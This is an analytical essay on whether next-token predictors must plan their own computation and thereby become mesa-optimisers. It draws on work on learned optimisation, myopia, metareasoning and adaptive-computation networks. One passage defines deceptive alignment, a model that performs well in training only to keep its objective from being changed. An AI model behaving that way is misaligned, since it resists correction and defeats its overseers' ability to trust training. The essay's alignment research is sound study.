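# Whether a predictive model can plan its own thinking and remain a predictor

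## Prediction loss, internal planning and mesa-optimisers

A predictor is a system that outputs its best estimates of what some data will show, and its trainers score it on how accurate those estimates are. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, begin as predictors because in the first stage of training they only estimate the next word of a text. No predictor has unlimited computation. Much of what happens in the world is relevant to what people will write next, but a network that must answer after a fixed amount of computation has to leave out nearly all of it.

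*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a competent predictor will probably need something like an agent's planning to manage this shortage. This complicates the hope of using predictors safely, which rests largely on the idea that a predictor has no aims beyond prediction. If competent predictors do plan, it matters what the planning is for and whether a system that plans is still a predictor.

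### Next-token prediction

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The training text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The score at position t is the log loss:

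loss at t = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The prediction loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22 nats, which is 0.47 lower. The reduction depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so going from 0.01 to 0.016 lowers the loss by the same amount. Trainers average the loss over all the positions in a batch of text.

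A model minimises its average log loss by assigning each outcome the probability its evidence supports, and much of the later argument depends on this property. Suppose that in some kind of context one word follows 70 per cent of the time and a single alternative follows otherwise. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If it assigns 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the average rises to 0.76. Any other departure from 0.7 also raises the average loss.

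As Jurafsky and Martin explain, this kind of training also uses teacher forcing, which means that after each position the procedure ignores the model's guess and supplies the true text up to the next position. So a model cannot make the word five places later easier to predict by guessing a convenient word now.

The training changes the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss. It then adjusts all the parameters and repeats the process on more text. Practitioners call this stage pre-training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts it with mid-training and post-training, which adapt the resulting predictor to useful tasks.

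Fine-tuning, or further training of a pre-trained model, does not always change what the score measures. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same next-token loss and, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes, replaces the huge corpus with a smaller one of higher quality. In preference training, people mark the better of two candidate replies, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The network still outputs a probability for each next token, but the reward does not measure how well those probabilities predict existing text.

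### What a network can run short of

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In most of them the number of layers is fixed, so a hard token gets no more layers than an easy one. Each layer reads and rewrites a list of numbers that represents the model's intermediate results at that token's position, and a mechanism called attention lets one position use results from earlier positions.

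A model therefore has several limited resources. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers will not finish within a single pass. The list of numbers at each position can hold only a limited amount of information, so storing facts for one purpose leaves less room for facts useful for another. Attention is also limited, because in the standard design its weights add up to one, and putting more weight on one earlier word leaves less for the others. The parameters can store only a finite number of facts and skills. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) refer to a model's "internal cognitive resources" and give time and attention as examples.

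Ordinary log loss does not penalise a model for using any of these, but a model that devotes capacity to one thing gives up accuracy somewhere else.

A model can get around the limit on layers by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces for its own use before it answers. Each token adds another forward pass that can use the earlier text. The 2023 paper classes this scratchpad as an external resource because the text leaves the network and returns as input. To use it well, the model has to decide how to break a question into pieces that are easier for that particular model than the whole.

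### Mesa-optimisers

Planning might turn a predictor into an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Producing good results doesn't make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, so the optimiser is the person who designed the cap.

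Training a network can involve two optimisers. Gradient descent, which the paper calls the base optimiser, searches over parameters for a low loss. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is a Greek-derived opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. The term describes the algorithm that the network as a whole carries out, not a separate agent inside it.

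Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. Gradient descent keeps whatever performs well on the training data, and more than one objective may do so. The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. A planner that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would score the same in training, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the objective the model was trained on, and the inner alignment problem is how to achieve it.

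Deceptive alignment is a more worrying way for a model's objective to differ from the training objective. A deceptively aligned model has a working understanding of what training selects for, and performs well to prevent training from changing its own objective until the threat of change has passed. This requires an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, since otherwise the model would gain nothing by waiting.

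Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal computation, so watching it perform will not settle the question. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents looked as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics that gradient descent had selected for winning, with no very coherent objective inside. The difference would show in unfamiliar situations, where a system that uses search can find new ways to pursue its objective, while one that relies on heuristics would carry on as before.

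*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) concedes that no general and precise account of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that the paper's definition covers only processes that select among candidates. The definition leaves out control processes such as a thermostat, which steers the temperature without comparing plans. But this narrowness is useful for asking whether predictors plan, because much of what a network does may be closer to a thermostat than to a planner.

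### Three degrees of internal prioritisation

Internal prioritisation means spending more of those resources on some parts of a problem than on others, by whatever mechanism. Every network that has learned anything does this, so its presence is not evidence of planning. It comes in at least three degrees, which a model reading a commercial contract can illustrate.

The weakest form is an allocation of capacity fixed by training. If most of the training text was in English, gradient descent will have devoted more parameters to English grammar than to Icelandic grammar. That allocation stays the same whatever text the model is reading.

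The next case is a learned rule that operates at run time. When the text reaches "the total sum due is", attention might go to the nearest figure with a currency sign. What the network attends to now depends on the input, and the rule may be subtle and very effective. But the network does not compare alternatives when it applies the rule; that happened during training, as gradient descent shaped the rule over many earlier contracts.

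A planned allocation is a choice among internal actions, which are steps that change what the model computes next but do not themselves change the outside world. Suppose the model has room for one more computation before it must answer. It could look back for a stated total, which it predicts would raise the probability it gives the right figure from 0.5 to 0.55, or it could add up the itemised amounts, which it predicts would raise that probability to 0.8. The expected reductions in loss are about 0.10 and 0.47 nats, so it adds up the amounts. The value of a computation, in this sense, is the expected improvement minus a penalty for the compute it uses. Agentic planning means choosing among possible actions by comparing their expected results against a goal, and the term plainly applies only to this kind of allocation.

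The line between a learned rule and a planned allocation isn't sharp. A network may contain a part that scores each option and picks the highest. It is comparing results if the score estimates how much the option would improve the prediction, but following a rule if the score is just a number that gradient descent tuned because that reduced the loss. It would help to know whether the score drops as soon as a familiar option stops being useful, or only after more training.

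A network that plans how to allocate its own computation fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser, because it searches over internal actions for those with the highest expected accuracy. But a mesa-optimiser need not plan its own computation. A network that predicts the moves in a chess game might count as one because it searches through continuations on the board, yet still divide up its layers in a fixed way.

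When would training produce search at run time, and when would it settle for rules? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model in 2019. Suppose a task comes in N kinds, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total amount P of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on making a network able to do an amount x of optimising for itself at run time, and it must spread the rest over all N kinds as tuned heuristics. Each kind then gets

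(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, training effort put into heuristics is spread more thinly, but effort put into run-time search is not. If f is smooth and each extra bit of search ability takes more training effort than the last, the best x is the point at which one more bit of search ability takes N bits of training effort. A more varied task therefore justifies putting more training effort into search, and predicting internet text is about as varied as tasks get.

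"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a pressure against search. Search takes time, so anything that penalises running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. A forward pass with a fixed number of layers limits running time tightly. Having few layers makes it more valuable to prioritise well but also harder to plan how, because comparing internal actions uses up some of the layers the planning is meant to save. The toy model cannot be used to determine which pressure is stronger in an actual language model.

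### Three questions to ask of a predictor

Even a model that clearly plans its own computation might remain a predictor, and a model that plans nothing might have ceased to be one. Three questions keep these matters apart:

1. What does training score the output on?
2. What does the internal allocation serve?
3. Does the output ever depart from the model's best estimate for the sake of a later gain?

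The first question is about the training set-up, and one can usually answer it by reading how the trainers computed the loss or the reward. The second is about what the network uses its internal resources for, which may be the present word, later words, or something unrelated to prediction. The third is about myopia. A myopic predictor makes each prediction as good as possible without regard to its effect on later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post, gives the example of a system that imitates a human. If the system is myopic, it will never give someone a simple plan just to make the person's next steps easier to imitate.

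*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post from 2023, shows why the second and third questions need separate answers, though both involve the future. In a transformer, later positions can use the computation done at earlier ones, so gradient descent shapes the earlier computation partly to improve later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) likewise traces features that look redundant for predicting the next token to particular components of the training signal. But the same training does not reward the model for choosing words that make the rest of the text easier to predict.

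Caspar Oesterheld gave a small example in the comments on the 2023 post. A model receives a number x and must predict the x-th Fibonacci number and then the one after it. A shared component interprets x, and two separate heads make the predictions, but only the first head is large enough to calculate Fibonacci numbers. For x = 10 the first answer is 55. One scheme would be for the first head to output 55.0000000000034, hiding the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals so that the second head need only add 34 to 55. Training will not produce this scheme, because the second head receives the true first answer rather than the first head's output, and training adjusts the first head's parameters only to reduce that head's own loss, which the extra digits increase.

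By contrast, both losses shape the shared component. If it is small, it will give up some accuracy on the first number where that gains more accuracy on the second. The first prediction is then worse than it might have been, but it is still the best estimate that the first head can make from what it receives.

Oesterheld's result depends on the training procedure. If the second head received the model's own first answer, and gradients from that head's loss could flow back through the answer, training would push the shared component to steer the first answer towards whatever helps the second. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and holds that rewarding only myopic prediction may produce a myopic model but does not guarantee one. The third question therefore has to be asked about the trained network as well as its loss.

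## The original argument, from predicting tomorrow's posts on a forum

Hubinger and colleagues made their claim about internal planning in reply to an objection. Their 2023 paper proposes a way to use a language model without turning it into an agent. The user conditions the model, usually with a prompt, so that the most likely continuation is something a capable and trustworthy person would write, and relies on that prediction. For example, someone who wants a research plan would have the model predict what a careful human researcher would write. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this approach must also be competitive, meaning it can do roughly what other ways of using the same model can.

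Agents may have an advantage over predictors because they make long-term plans. The paper's first answer is that people make plans too, so a model that predicts people will also produce their plans, at least for tasks that some group of highly capable people could do. But a researcher's plan covers how to use the researcher's time, not how a network should use its layers and attention while predicting what the researcher would write. So an agentic model that managed its own resources well might beat a predictor that managed them badly, even on a task that the predicted researcher could have done.

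Hubinger and colleagues reply that a model whose task is prediction may still use planning to manage its internal resources, and they think this is "probably necessary for all practical competent predictors". Their example is a predictor whose goal is to forecast what will appear tomorrow on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI alignment. It could not do this by modelling the entire world without prioritising, so it has to pick out the parts that bear directly on the posts. They conclude that this makes it a mesa-optimiser "in some capacity". They think it may be possible to align such an optimiser with prediction, but they warn that it could also manage its resources in the wrong way.

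Log loss also draws a model's capacity towards details that few users care about, such as which of two synonyms an author will pick. The paper describes this as another possible handicap for predictors, though probably a small one. Such details are easier to predict than large-scale matters, so the gains from them run out sooner, and more capacity then goes to the large-scale matters. A prompt that sets the format and tone would also help if the model can shift its capacity to suit the prompt. To do this, the model must allocate capacity according to the input, but it doesn't have to compare options to choose the allocation.

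### From selecting to planning

The argument can be laid out in six steps:

1. A model has limited computation for each prediction, and far more of the world bears on the text than it can model.
2. A competent predictor must therefore model some things and leave out others.
3. What is worth modelling changes from one prediction to the next, so the selection must depend on the input.
4. To select well enough on each input, the predictor must compare the expected results of different internal actions, which is planning.
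5. A system that searches over options by an objective represented inside it is a mesa-optimiser.
6. Any practical competent predictor is therefore a mesa-optimiser in some capacity.

The paper goes from the need for selection to the mesa-optimiser in two sentences, and steps 3 and 4 reconstruct the intermediate reasoning the argument requires.

The limit on computation is hard to dispute, and it means a competent predictor leaves things out, but the predictor need not choose what to leave out while predicting. Most omissions date from training. If a model's parameters hold nothing about the tides at some small harbour, the network needs no step that rules out modelling those tides when it predicts a forum post. Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, because simulating more of the world brings diminishing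 returns in accuracy. Training could produce most of that difference in detail before the model makes any predictions on the forum.

Whether the selection must also depend on the input is an empirical question. For internet text it almost certainly must, because the facts that help predict a post on interpretability are of little use for predicting one on government policy. Transformers meet this requirement by design, since their attention weights depend on the text.

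The weak step in the argument is the move from selecting what to consider to planning, because a learned rule can also fit the selection to the input. The forum example makes planning look more necessary than it is, because the reader imagines being a person whose goal is to forecast tomorrow's posts. That person may never have tried the task and would have to deliberate about what to consider, whereas gradient descent has shaped a network's selections over an enormous number of texts.

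The paper gives a separate reason to expect optimisation inside a very capable predictor. It argues that such a predictor would not be a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting agents such as humans should take some degree of optimisation. But this optimisation would be a search over what the predicted person might do. A network could run that search, like the search over chess moves, with a fixed division of its layers.

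Step 5 is mostly a matter of definition. A small component that compared three possible uses of the next layer and chose the one with the highest expected accuracy would be searching by an internal objective, even if the rest of the network ran on heuristics. It is doubtful that this would make the whole network a mesa-optimiser, and the paper seems to allow for that with the words "in some capacity". But the paper states its conclusion too confidently. It says that this "does ensure" a mesa-optimiser, although its premise is only that planning is "probably" necessary.

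### The value of a computation

To tell whether a predictor needs to plan, it helps to know exactly what planning one's own computation would involve. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about. In their theory an agent treats a computation as an action and chooses it for its expected effect on a later decision. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c, for an agent with beliefs b, as

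VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ′ E[U(a′) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

U is the utility of an external action, and b′ stands for the beliefs the agent would have after the computation. The agent doesn't yet know those beliefs, so the outer expectation averages over the possibilities. Inside that expectation, the first term is the expected utility of the best action after computing, and the second is the expected utility of the best action now. The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses this criterion for AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Some of the steps these agents weigh, such as getting a new observation, are not purely internal.

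For a predictor the external action is the list of probabilities it outputs, and the utility is minus the log loss. The best output is always the predictor's actual beliefs, and the loss it then expects is the entropy of those beliefs:

H(b) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The benefit of a computation is therefore H(b) minus the expected value of H(b′), which is the uncertainty the predictor expects to remove. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that an author will post tomorrow, and recalling the author's habits would move this to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Either way, the entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so the computation is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.37 nats.

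This makes a log-loss predictor unusual among decision-makers. Liu (1999), in notes on a chapter of Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing*, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than their benefit justifies, and those that cannot make a difference. Suppose a forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of an outcome could do a calculation that would leave them either 98 or 82 per cent sure, with equal probability. The calculation is no use if they only have to name the likelier outcome, because their answer will be the same either way, but under log loss it improves their expected score by about 0.04 nats. Almost any relevant computation improves a predictor's score a little, so a predictor has more computations worth considering than other decision-makers do.

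The formula is hard to apply because an agent must estimate what a computation will show before doing it, and because the value of one computation may depend on others that follow. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time to run only some of the possible simulations. One simulation may not give the manager enough confidence not to evacuate a city, while two might, so a manager who values each simulation as if it were the last will run too few.

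Callaway and colleagues treat deliberation as a series of moves between states of belief, each with a penalty, until a special action ends it. Solving this exactly is intractable in general, so their method estimates the value of each computation from four quantities, using weights learned in advance: the benefit of one more computation, the benefit of perfect information about everything, the benefit of perfect information about only what the computation bears on, and the penalty for computing. They tested it on an agent that had to decide when to stop gathering evidence and make a yes-or-no prediction. The learned policy came within 5.19 per cent of the best possible score, and averaged 20.3 per cent better than a policy that treats every computation as the last. Such an agent does plan, since it compares expected results as it goes, but it uses a formula tuned by training to compare them.

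De Sabbata and colleagues take the calculation out of run time altogether. They fine-tune language models on chains of thought that score well on

log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

where x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain and l(z) its length in tokens. The first two terms give the reduction in log loss on the answer that the chain brings about, and γ, which they set at 0.1, is the price of a token. Only the trainer can calculate this score, because it depends on the correct answer. For each question the model writes four chains, and the procedure trains it on those that score above the average. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that selects chains only for reaching the right answer. A Llama model with three billion parameters wrote 171 tokens per answer instead of 223, at about the same accuracy (50.1 against 47.4 per cent, with overlapping error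 margins). Its chains were up to 50 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones.

That model thinks more about harder questions, and the value of computation shaped how it does so. But the procedure doesn't require the model to estimate the value of another token as it writes, because a learned rule that recognised hard-looking questions would earn the same score.

### A budget of six units

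Suppose a model has 6 units of computation for predicting tomorrow's forum posts (all numbers here are invented). Modelling the regular authors takes 4 units and reduces the loss by 0.30 nats per token. Modelling the weekly posting pattern takes 1 unit and reduces the loss by 0.12. Modelling world news takes 5 units and reduces the loss by only 0.02 on most days, but by 0.50 on the day of a major AI release, when everybody writes about the release. Assume that these reductions add up and that the model does each job fully or not at all.

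| What the model works on | Units | Saving on an ordinary day (nats) | Saving on a release day (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors only | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| News only | 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Authors and weekly pattern | 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| News and weekly pattern | 6 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

On an ordinary day the model should work on the authors and the weekly pattern. On a release day it should work on the news instead of the authors. The formula subtracts the accuracy that the same units of computation would have gained elsewhere. If that is 0.05 nats per unit, the net value on an ordinary day is 0.10 for the authors, 0.07 for the weekly pattern and −0.23 for the news, which gives the right selection. On a release day, however, the same rate makes all three worthwhile, and together they would take 10 units, which is too many. The rate has to rise to about 0.08 before the authors drop out. A unit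 of computation is worth more when it has more good uses, and the model has to account for this to apply the formula correctly.

Choosing at run time what to model gains little over a fixed allocation when release days are rare. If a fraction q of days are release days, always modelling the authors and the weekly pattern saves 0.42 nats, while a perfect choice that used no computation itself would save an average of 0.42 + 0.20q. With one release every twenty days, the advantage is 0.01 nats on average. The advantage is largest, at nearly 0.12 nats, when about 58 per cent of days are release days. Above that point, the better fixed allocation is to the news and the weekly pattern.

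Choosing also uses computation. Suppose that working out what sort of day it is and comparing the options takes 1 unit. On an ordinary day the model has a unit to spare, so it loses nothing. On a release day it has 5 units left, which is enough only for the news, so it saves 0.50 nats instead of 0.62. The average advantage of planning shrinks from 0.20q to 0.08q. If the comparison takes 2 units, the model has only 4 left on either kind of day, and the best it can do is model the authors, which saves 0.30 nats. It would then do 0.12 nats worse every day than the fixed allocation, even if it judged every option correctly.

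A learned rule may get most of the gain without the computation needed to compare the two allocations. If release days have a recognisable sign, such as a company's announcement in the text the model has already read, training can teach the model to switch allocations when that sign appears. If recognising the sign takes almost no computation, the model saves 0.42 on ordinary days and 0.62 on release days. The changing value of the news is therefore a reason for selection to depend on the input, but not yet a reason for planning.

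The rule does worse than a planner when an event matters for the same reason as a product announcement but looks different. Suppose a government bans large training runs. Thinking about the news would again save 0.50 nats, but the text contains no product announcement, so the rule still directs thinking to the authors. A planner could raise its estimate for the news because the regular authors all have a stake in the ban. Even if the planner spent 1 unit comparing the options, it would save 0.50 nats, while the rule would save 0.42. This works only if the planner's estimates, which also come from training, generalize to new kinds of event better than the rule does. A planner that had learned to give the news a high estimate only when the text contained a product announcement would make the same mistake.

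So planning has an advantage when the best allocation changes in ways that training did not cover and the model knows enough to work out the change with little computation. It is much more obvious that prediction calls for selection than that it often presents such cases.

### Where planning how to plan stops

If allocating resources well takes planning, and planning itself uses resources, then a model would seem to need another plan for those. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. An agent has to decide how much to save, but it can also choose how to deliberate about that, and how to choose among ways of deliberating. Each enlargement of the problem seems to call for another. Some theorists have tried to solve the problem at the limit of this hierarchy. Thorstad points out that the resources needed to solve the enlarged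 problems grow rapidly while the benefits soon diminish, so the limit has little to do with the problems that agents of bounded ability face.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give a practical way to stop. They divide the total time into three parts:

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

The agent spends time tₑ carrying out a solution, tₘ planning how to solve the problem and tₘₘ deciding how to divide its time between the two. If the aim is to finish soon, it should keep planning until another second of planning saves only one second of execution. The regress ends because tₘₘ can be a small constant. In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, an answer has a value of 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of work, and each second of delay reduces that value by c. The best time to stop is then −ln(c/k)/k. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds, and doubling c reduces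 it to 2.23 seconds. The agent needs about 0.01 seconds to calculate this because Horvitz and Breese had already derived the formula.

Gradient descent could do the same for a network by putting the hard part into its parameters before it makes any prediction. Russell and Wefald had a similar idea. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of another chapter of their book, they insist on the importance of compilation, which turns knowledge an agent would have to reason with into a form it can use directly.

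Shortcuts of this kind are needed because choosing what to deliberate about can itself be computationally hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove this for three settings, which most real metareasoning systems would have to include as special cases. The six-unit budget helps show why. Three jobs can be combined in only eight ways, but twenty can be combined in more than a million. A system short of computation therefore can't metareason perfectly, though *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that some metareasoning can still be better than none. The usual compromise is to pick the computation with the best immediate return, as the manager in the tornado example might.

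This means that no network plans all of its allocation. At some level, a rule has to determine when to compare options, which ones to compare and for how long. One general planning procedure may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each of many situations, as in the 2019 toy model. The planner may therefore be useful even though a rule good enough to run it could perhaps make the allocation directly. Step 4 of the argument about predictors is most plausible if it is limited to planning at one level, with rules above and below it.

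### Wider arguments for choosing what to compute

The essayist Gwern had earlier defended a much broader claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only produces information for people to act on, as a route planner does, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Some people hoped that restricting AI to tools would make it safe. Gwern replies that agents will be better even at inference, because a system infers more efficiently when it can choose what to compute and on which data. Gwern finds such choices at every level, including which parts of an input a network attends to and how long it spends on them, which examples it trains on, how it is designed, and which experiments to run in the outside world.

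Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting, apart from giving its answer. It will therefore match the tool where actions don't help, and it can do better where they do. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn not to act where acting is useless, and that its horizon is long enough for it to benefit from exploration.

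The proof needs more than this to apply to a predictor's internal actions. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may find neither. It also assumes that an agent can decline to act without using any computation. A model that always uses two of its six units of computation to decide what to do cannot reproduce the fixed-allocation model as a special case. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train, but bases the claim on their final performance. Gwern also mentions that a network trained only to reduce error will think for as long as it can on every problem unless trainers penalize each step.

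The examples in the essay are better evidence for adaptive computation than for planning. In one toy problem, a learner that chooses its own data needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, instead of 1/ε. To locate a cut-off point on a line within a thousandth of the line's length, for instance, a learner that receives points at random needs roughly a thousand of them, while one that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval needs about ten. The second learner's questions depend on earlier answers, but it follows a fixed rule and never compares the expected results of different questions. In another example, customers do make a small comparison. Those who look at two queues and join the shorter one get nearly all of the improvement in waiting times that they would get from looking at more. If a network's internal choices are like this, even very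 crude planning might be worth the computation it takes.

*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of the claim that is closer to the 2023 argument. According to the post, a capable predictor makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to put first and whether to continue or answer, and training has optimised all of them. This is true of any good network if "decision" covers whatever a learned rule does, so it doesn't show that a network that selects computations also plans them. A commenter disputes the post's larger conclusions, arguing that gradient descent would weaken any part of a model that gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. The objection doesn't apply to a model that plans its own computation to improve the present prediction, since training would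 reinforce that.

An argument from 2026 offers a different reason why language models might develop metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. To predict what someone will do in a negotiation, it helps to know what they expect from the other side. When the other side is the model itself, that person's expectations are partly about the model, so the model needs some picture of itself to predict well. The pressure to develop one comes mainly after pre-training, when developers train models to satisfy users and deploy them among people and other AI systems. On this view, metacognition is convergent, meaning that models with different designs and training will tend to develop it. They could do so without an internal reward function. Their apparent actions would be predictions about their own behaviour that come true because the models make them.

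Metacognition in this sense is self-modelling. A model could predict its own replies very well while allocating its layers by a fixed rule. Self-modelling would still be useful to a planner, because the value of a calculation depends on how likely that particular model is to get it right. But the social pressure towards self-modelling is weak during pre-training, because the text already exists and nobody in it reacts to the model's predictions.

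## Networks that ration capacity and computation by learned rules

Training can make a network very selective without giving it any means of planning. In the simplest example, the network selects which features to represent. A feature is any property of the input that helps prediction, such as the text being in French or a number being a price. The network holds its intermediate results in a list of numbers with a fixed length, or number of dimensions, and text has many more features worth tracking than the list has dimensions.

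### Three features in two dimensions

A network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its intermediate results. If it has at least as many dimensions as features, the directions can all be at right angles, and no feature disturbs another. With fewer dimensions, the network must drop some features or let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

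Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures the feature's own signal, and the denominator adds the interference from the others. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

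At the minimum of the loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every partly represented feature. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even at full capacity, and it gets none if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. This result doesn't describe how gradient descent approaches the minimum.

Scherlis and colleagues work out the allocation for a toy network that has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its features. Take three features with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a network with two dimensions. Each feature is absent eight times out of nine, and otherwise has a strength of 3 or −3. The best capacities are then

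Cᵢ = (4/3) · vᵢ/λ − 1/3, cut off at 0 and 1

where vᵢ is the feature's weight and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to 2. Here λ is 2.4, and the capacities are 1, 0.78 and 0.22. The first feature has a dimension to itself, while the other two lie along the remaining one with squared lengths of 1.87 and 0.53. For either of these two, extra capacity would reduce the loss at a rate of 11.5 per unit. The rate for the first feature is 18, but no feature can use more than one dimension.

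Sharing a dimension works here because the features are rare. The overlap adds a false term to the output only when the second and third features are both present, which happens once in 81 cases. If each feature were present at least one time in five, with its strength adjusted to keep its variance the same, the best network would use the whole dimension for the second feature and drop the third. Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks with six features and three neurons, and these followed the predicted pattern.

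An ideal planner with a fixed budget would also even out marginal benefits, as in the example of the six units of computation. The toy network does this without a planner, because gradient descent compared the benefits during training. However, the allocation is the same for every input, so the third feature has a capacity of 0.22 even when it is the only one present.

### Skills in order of use

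*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* applies a similar idea to skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that what a network knows comes in discrete units, each of which it has either learned or not. Some units reduce the loss more than others, so the best-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. They also suppose that the frequency with which prediction uses each unit follows a power law. If the k-th unit helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and every unit saves the same amount where it helps, then a network that has learned the first n units has a loss of

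L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

If every unit also uses the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same law as the network grows. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in the first six Pythia language models, so doubling the parameters lowers the average loss by about 5.6 per cent.

They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask is to determine whether an odd or even number of three particular bits are set in a 100-bit string. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly starting with the most common, but the average loss fell smoothly. In real text, the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting those tokens draws on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theoretical model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates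 how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

If this account is even roughly right, a small model learns nothing about the tides at a minor harbour because hardly any text depends on them. The ability to choose what to compute might come early in the order of learning, since it could help with many kinds of text, but only if it improved prediction more than the ordinary skills competing for the same parameters.

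### Rules that operate at run time

Attention lets a network select information according to its input. Each position in a transformer produces a query, which the network compares with a key at every earlier position, and the resulting scores determine how much information each position contributes. Many large models also use expert routing, in which a small layer scores several sub-networks for each token and only the few with the highest scores run. This changes which parameters process a token, but usually not how much computation the token gets.

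Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, made the amount of computation per token vary as well. At a given layer, a router scores every token in the sequence and sends only the top k through, while the rest skip the layer. Because k is fixed in advance, the total computation is known, but which tokens receive it depends on the text. These models performed as well as ordinary ones trained with the same computation, used a fraction of the computation per forward pass, and could be more than 50 per cent faster at each step of text generation.

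Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so they can stop after fewer loops on an easy token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, with up to four loops. The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and match standard transformers of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

After each loop, an exit gate turns the current intermediate results into a probability λ of stopping at that point. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

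CDF(n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a threshold q. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the running total goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

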